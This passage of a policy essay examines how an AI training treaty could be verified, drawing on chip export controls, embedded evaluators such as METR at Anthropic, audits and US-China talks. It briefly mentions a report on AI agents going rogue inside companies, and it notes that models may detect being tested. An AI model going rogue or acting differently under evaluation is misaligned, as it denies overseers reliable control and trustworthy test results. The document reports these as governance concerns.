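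The most useful idea on the list is to detect hidden research through the large clusters that inspectors already watch. Someone who discovers a better method on a hidden server will eventually want to use it at scale. If developers must submit their training code, an unfamiliar method in a big run would reveal the earlier research. Capability tests could work similarly, because a model that performs much better than its declared compute and methods would suggest has had some unexplained help. Researchers can't yet predict capabilities well enough for such a gap to be more than a reason to ask questions.

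AI may undo some of this, because once AI systems do most of the research, a secret project will need chips but hardly any people, leaving almost nobody to blow the whistle. Scher thinks this is partly offset because closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

### Evaluators with desks at the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators to check its safety practices, and compared them to bank supervisors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the first arrangement a month later. Six METR staff got company equipment, desks and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR publishes its own conclusions. Anthropic can't veto them but can require redactions.

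For eleven weeks, from August to late October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time evaluators inside Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and training compute, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

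The public can't check that conclusion. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, which the company said could help other developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to reveal this and to say which findings depended on the redacted evidence. Redactions were a much smaller problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, nothing important to that report's conclusions was missing.

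The difference probably arises because companies can discuss how their agents might misbehave without telling rivals how to build better ones, but the evidence on how fast they are improving is a trade secret. A treaty that limited research would need that second kind of evidence, so companies would redact the information the verifier needed.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, while OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

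Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at will, and METR's people are too close to those they examine. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges is right about authority, since evaluators who are there by invitation can't compel anything. The complaint about closeness is serious but harder to reconcile with METR's record, which includes telling readers that Anthropic's argument fell short and that most of the key evidence was missing.

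### Powers that a company can't withdraw

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had legal authority to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). This is the nearest thing in force to a treaty inspector's right to examine a model. Losing the European market would hurt a company that sells its models widely more than one that keeps its best model for its own researchers.

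American states have started with disclosure. California's SB 53 lets companies design their own risk practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. The approach would be a weak basis for a treaty, because each side would want the other to meet a common standard rather than one written by the other side's companies.

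Illinois goes further and will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) explains that this is the first state law to do so. At the sixfold rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by five-sixths between audits, and a company could train, release and replace several models in that time. Evaluators who are continuously present avoid this problem, so a treaty would ideally combine Illinois's legal compulsion with METR's continuous presence.

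### What an export audit would add

An export compliance audit of the approved company's data centre would be much simpler. The auditor would draw 300 serial numbers at random, find the chips, verify their cryptographic keys, trace the company's owners, read the customer list and check who could enter the building. Each check has a right answer recorded before the audit. The audit might take a few days and would reveal few secrets to the auditor. The company would pass even if nobody had ever tested its model.

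Under BIS's January rule on H200s, an American laboratory measures a chip's speed, and any competent laboratory would get about the same figure a month later. A model's test result, by contrast, depends on how hard the tester tries, how much the tester may modify the model, and whether the model detects that it is being tested. The laboratory can also test a sample from each batch because the chips in it are alike, whereas every new model needs its own test.

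Some habits from chip enforcement would carry over. An inspector who matches serial numbers to shipping records already understands why the hash of a tested model has to match the training transcript. Physical security and access logs protect a model's weights as well as the chips, which matters because the tests would mean little if someone could swap the weights afterwards. A treaty could also copy, almost word for word, the January rule's ban on laboratories with a financial stake in the deal. Anthropic likewise says its evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. Neither rule covers friendships, which are the main concern Gyges raises and are hard to avoid while so few people know how to test a frontier model.

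## Who may inspect whom

The approved company lets the auditor sample 300 serial numbers at its data centre because it wants to keep buying chips. A treaty inspector would have no such leverage over a developer in a country that makes its own chips. The inspector would use the same technique but would need a different basis for the right to use it.

### What a buyer agrees to

In a chip deal, the seller's government sets the terms. BIS can ask for ownership records, security plans and site visits, and a buyer who refuses doesn't get the chips. The buyer consents to these conditions but has little say in them, and gets no right to inspect anything in return. G42 has made many promises to the US government about its own data centres, but nobody has proposed that Emirati inspectors visit American ones, such as those in Memphis.

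This leverage is greatest just before a sale. Suppose a buyer keeps 100,000 H100s running by replacing 20,000 a year, and each chip lasts five years. If Washington stopped the sales, the buyer would still have 80,000 chips a year later, enough to do 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days instead of 29. After three years it would have 40,000 chips, and the same run would take 72 days. The buyer would therefore have plenty of time to break its promises if it had decided to. The threat of stopping sales works mainly on companies that want the next generation of chips, since a developer stuck with old ones falls behind its rivals.

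### When each side inspects the other

A treaty between the United States and China would apply in the United States as well as in China. Under MIRI's draft, for example, Chinese inspectors would have to approve large American training runs before they began.

Rivals have accepted similar inspections before. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles, Soviet inspectors watched the gate of a missile plant in Utah for thirteen years while American inspectors did the same at a plant in Votkinsk, Russia. Those inspectors could count and measure missiles at the gate without learning how to build them, but an inspector who has to confirm what a data centre computed needs to see much more.

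Under export control, BIS imposes conditions on foreign buyers without requiring American data centres to admit anyone. A treaty to verify AI training would need the United States to consent to inspections at home, and Washington would have to make its own companies admit inspectors from the country they most fear will copy them.

Under a treaty, information would also flow both ways. In a chip deal, the buyer's records go to the exporter and to Washington. A treaty would require the United States to give China a list of its large clusters and their locations. Satellites can already find most of the big commercial clusters, so listing those would reveal little. Clusters that belong to the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies pose a harder problem. Listing them would tell China where they are, but omitting them would leave China unsure whether they were hiding a forbidden training run. The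 same problem would arise in reverse for the Chinese military's clusters.

Reciprocal inspections give negotiators a strong reason to work out how to protect secrets, because their own companies will be inspected too. By contrast, the conditions that BIS sets for foreign buyers don't apply to anyone in Washington, so officials have little reason to make them less intrusive.

### Judging an alarm

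BIS judges its own cases. If it suspects that a cloud company in Johor is passing chips to China, it can refuse the next licence or put the company on the Entity List. The company can ask to be removed, but American officials decide that too. They can act without proof because the US government loses little if it wrongly refuses a sale.

A treaty body would often have evidence that was about as good as a coin toss. Suppose inspectors have power meters at 1,000 data centres, and one of them is hiding a training run. The running score that Kimpson and colleagues tested should falsely flag about one honest site in a thousand, and within a day it caught 87% of the runs that used the best disguise. The inspectors can expect about 1 false alarm and 0.87 true ones, so the chance that a flagged site is cheating is

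0.87 ÷ (0.87 + 1) ≈ 47%

BIS could comfortably refuse a sale on those odds. A government that used the same odds to publicly accuse a rival of breaking a treaty would be wrong more often than right, and after a few such mistakes nobody would believe its next accusation. The treaty would need a further step, such as an unannounced visit or a re-run of the suspect job, and the accused state would have to allow it.

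Somebody would then have to rule on the accusation. If each government can veto the ruling, the accused one will use its veto. If a majority of members can decide, powerful states may refuse to join. Schemes like the Oxford neutral data centre reduce the problem, because a program that both sides have inspected returns a pass or a fail, which leaves less to argue about. Such schemes can't help if the accused state refuses to bring in the data.

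The consequences of a proven violation also differ. Avellar stresses that export checks only detect violations and need investigators and penalties behind them. BIS has penalties, including fines, prosecution and the loss of future chips. But neither the United States nor China could cut off the other's developers from chips sold by their own country's companies, such as Huawei and Nvidia.

Each side could still hurt the other through trade. In 2025, China responded to American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, which reduced supplies to the United States. But restricting minerals wouldn't undo the training run.

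The remaining response is to leave the treaty and train a large model too. Suppose both countries have 100,000 H100s and one secretly starts a 100-day run above the cap. If inspectors prove this on day 60 and the other country starts its own run the same day, it finishes 60 days behind. With equal clusters, the cheat's lead is as long as the time it takes to prove the violation, so slow judges would make cheating worthwhile. This response also ends with two models above the cap, which the treaty was meant to prevent.

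### Export checks as a trial run

IAPS thinks governments should use export control to prepare for monitoring international AI agreements. In its report, Avellar argues that such agreements may become necessary as AI systems grow more capable, and that they would need credible monitoring. Export control lets officials try out that monitoring now in a narrow setting. This would be worth doing even without a treaty, because it would catch smugglers.

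The argument is a good one because smugglers are real opponents with money at stake, so they provide a better test than a laboratory exercise. The report also covers only methods that officials could introduce within about a year, so the trial could finish long before the results were needed for a treaty.

BIS may struggle to run the trial alone. IAPS says that the bureau has a small budget and outdated technology, and that the $450 million the administration requested for 2027 would not close the gap. IAPS therefore wants exporters or private auditors to do much of the checking, with BIS accrediting the auditors. No accreditation system exists yet, but one could train hundreds of people to inspect data centres, and a treaty body would need such people. China would be very unlikely to accept auditors accredited by the US Commerce Department, but another body could accredit the same firms.

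The trial would still leave the hardest parts untested, because the people being inspected want something from the inspector, the inspector trusts the company that made the chips, and the cheaters are usually smuggling rings with no intelligence service to help them. It would not show whether an American developer can admit a foreign inspector without losing its secrets.

Governments could test reciprocal inspection separately and fairly cheaply. British or Japanese auditors could locate a sample of chips in an American data centre, then watch the operator re-run a few declared jobs, while American auditors did the same in Britain or Japan. This wouldn't be a full rehearsal for a treaty with China, because allies would forgive mistakes that rivals would not, but it would at least subject an American operator to foreign inspection.

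### Chips in return for regulation

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes to join the two jobs. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, would use access to chips to persuade states to regulate frontier AI. The proposal has three layers:

1. Each state regulates its own developers. They notify the government before a frontier training run, and later might need its approval. Large data centres report how their chips are used, and in time inspectors check the reports.
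2. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, certifies that each state's regulation is good enough. It also promotes research and shares the benefits of AI.
3. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only states with certified regulation may import the most advanced chips.

The third layer is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections and get help with nuclear energy. It would begin with a registry and a unique identifier for each chip, then add random audits and on-chip security features, and finally strengthen the agency's inspections.

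Belfield expects one set of inspections to serve both purposes. Inspectors who visit a data centre to compare its chips with its usage reports would also notice if anyone had smuggled chips out. The plan looks feasible because only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

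BIS currently asks where a buyer is and who owns it. Under Belfield's agreement it would also have to ask whether the buyer's government regulates training, so a customer in a friendly country with poor regulation could lose access to chips. Of the ideas for using export control to support a treaty, this one gives inspectors the most authority, because a state that expelled them would lose its chip supply.

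The threat of a chip import ban would give some countries more reason to accept inspections than others. A country like Malaysia, which buys its advanced chips from abroad, would have a strong reason to comply. The United States would have much less, since its own companies design the chips. It imports most of them from factories in Taiwan, so a ban could in principle apply to it too, but Taiwan depends on American military support and is very unlikely to enforce one. The NPT has the same imbalance, because it doesn't require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections.

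If China passed strong laws on frontier training and the agency certified them, the country would qualify for the best chips under the agreement. BIS would still want to refuse, because it worries about the Chinese army as well as about unsafe models. Washington would have to choose between keeping chips from the Chinese army and rewarding China for regulating training. If Beijing expected a refusal anyway, the offer of chips would give it no incentive to pass the laws.

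The plan also assumes that the best models will keep needing more compute. In 2024, Belfield thought that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP might be possible by 2030, using tens of millions of H100s, and that only five to ten companies would need watching. He conceded that the case would weaken if algorithms improved a lot or distributed training became practical. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than a two-thousandth of the compute in that projected run. The largest runs may still grow as Belfield expected, but a state can now do a lot without them.

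### How much chips can buy

Chatham House, a British think tank, is sceptical that chips are worth so much in a negotiation. In *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (Chatham House, 2026), published in April, it gives three reasons for thinking that American hardware is no longer the chokepoint it was:

- Smuggling is widespread, and demand is so high that many intermediaries will break the rules for profit.
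- Developers can improve models through better algorithms and design. DeepSeek built competitive models under the controls, at a much lower cost than its American competitors.
- Countries also gain from spreading AI through their economies, and the smaller models that companies use for specific jobs don't need the best chips.

The first reason matters most for inspections. A state has little incentive to admit inspectors in return for chips that its companies can smuggle in or rent abroad. BIS's November rule on remote access should therefore make the offer of legal chips somewhat more attractive, and so would any law that made smuggling harder.

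The second reason is less decisive than it looks. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies. DeepSeek did well with fewer chips, but it would presumably have done better with more. A developer in that position should still be willing to make concessions to get more chips.

Chatham House recommends several layers of control instead of reliance on chips: compute thresholds, limits on who may run powerful models and at what scale, and checks on who uses them through the cloud. Evading all three would be much harder than evading chip controls alone. But more efficient algorithms weaken compute thresholds as well as chip controls.

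Its complaint about American inconsistency is more damaging to any deal. Washington scrapped the Diffusion Rule and relaxed the controls on H200s while Congress was trying to tighten chip controls. A government will accept years of inspections in return for chips only if it believes the chips will keep coming. Chatham House advises America's partners to be careful about depending on technology they don't control, and they could reasonably apply that advice to a deal like this.

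### Tracking and Chinese trust

Checks developed for export control could also make China less willing to accept any checks. If Beijing sees tracking as an American weapon, it may reject the same tools in a treaty and push its companies towards Chinese chips.

In 2025, China's top cybersecurity regulator responded to American politicians' calls for location checks on chips by summoning Nvidia to ask whether its chips contained backdoors that would let the United States get around their security, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The questions concerned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

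Nvidia used the episode to argue against compulsory controls. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that a hidden kill switch or backdoor would damage global trust in American technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Reber compared such features to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip that would have let the US government read private communications. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in opposing these controls, and a publicly known location check isn't a hidden switch, but a Chinese customer may not be able to tell the two apart from the outside.

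Other governments might also copy the requirement. Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* reports that industry critics fear reciprocal rules and a more fragmented supply chain. Reciprocal rules would help a treaty, since verifiers will need Chinese chips to support location checks too. They would help much less if each country designed its system so that only its own officials could read the results.

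Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the worry that buyers who distrust tracked chips might turn to Huawei, when the administration wants the world to depend on American AI hardware. It responds that Huawei remains far behind in quality and scale. That argument probably holds for a European cloud company, which would lose money by switching, but it is weaker for China, where the government can tell companies what to buy.

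The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which defends the Chip Security Act, replies that ping-based checks show only a chip's rough region, not the model, data or computations on it. It adds that chip operators already collect more invasive data, such as each chip's power use and temperature. The fund is right that location reveals less than these readings, but the comparison may not reassure Beijing, because Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used readings of that kind to detect training. A Chinese customer might conclude that it should worry about those readings too.

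*How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025), from the American think tank Brookings, makes a different objection, that cutting off American chips pushes China to develop its own, and that selling to China would protect America's lead. BIS has been willing to consider licences for H200s since January 2026, which offers a partial test of this argument. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that there had been "a paucity of orders" while China tried to build its own chips. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind.

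Reopening sales has not obviously slowed China's efforts, but this is a weak test. The H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip, its licences carry many conditions, and experts doubted from the start that Beijing would let companies buy it. Chinese firms may have wanted H200s but been discouraged from ordering them, or may have preferred to rent better chips abroad. Bessent also had a political reason to play down China's progress.

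As China orders fewer American chips, American sales records cover a shrinking share of its chips, and the threat to stop sales matters less. But a China with its own chips would have fewer reasons to see treaty inspections as a condition imposed by a supplier, and it could ask to inspect American chips on the same terms.

China's suspicion is mostly about American features inside American chips. It doesn't show how Beijing would respond to a network-cable recorder that Chinese engineers had helped build, or to a power meter that both sides had opened and examined. Most export-control effort is going into features of the kind China suspects, including Nvidia's own location software. Officials who hope to reuse this work in a treaty would do well to put some of that effort into tools that don't require anyone to trust the chipmaker.

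### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI risk. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, officials discussed guardrails and planned a protocol on keeping the most powerful models away from non-state "bad actors", as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Bessent said that Beijing was interested because the United States was ahead. This may be true, but the leading country also has less reason to accept limits. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because they might cause the United States to lose its lead.

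On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a way to communicate, not as a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. The talks therefore did not include Belfield's bargain of chips in return for regulation.

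China's commerce ministry later called these talks the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials and the Treasury led on AI, which may explain why the results look more like a trade agenda than an arms control one.

Trump and Xi approved the channel for AI incidents at their Washington summit later that week and set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence". Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. The White House said that both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence" as the new name for AI, but the Chinese government's English text still calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

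Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An international body with the power to inspect American data centres would be a clear case of what he opposes.

The most promising development for a future treaty came on 10 November, when Bessent said that the US and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared test methods would help an inspector later, because two governments that test differently will argue about the results. However, sharing methods would not give either government the right to test the other's models.

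The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day BIS's rule on remote access took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) that Xi had called for more coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, but did not mention a military agreement. Neither account describes any exchange of testing methods.

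At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed global AI rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remain unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

None of these agreements provides for verifying training. They set no compute threshold, and they do not require either country to declare training runs, register clusters or admit inspectors. Even the promise about military decisions has no announced means of verification. It would be very hard to check, because there is less physical evidence of whether a human made a decision than there is of a training run.

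The incident channel could still become useful as a private way for a government to ask about something odd it saw at a foreign data centre. For now, the government that asks has no agreed way to check the answer. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.
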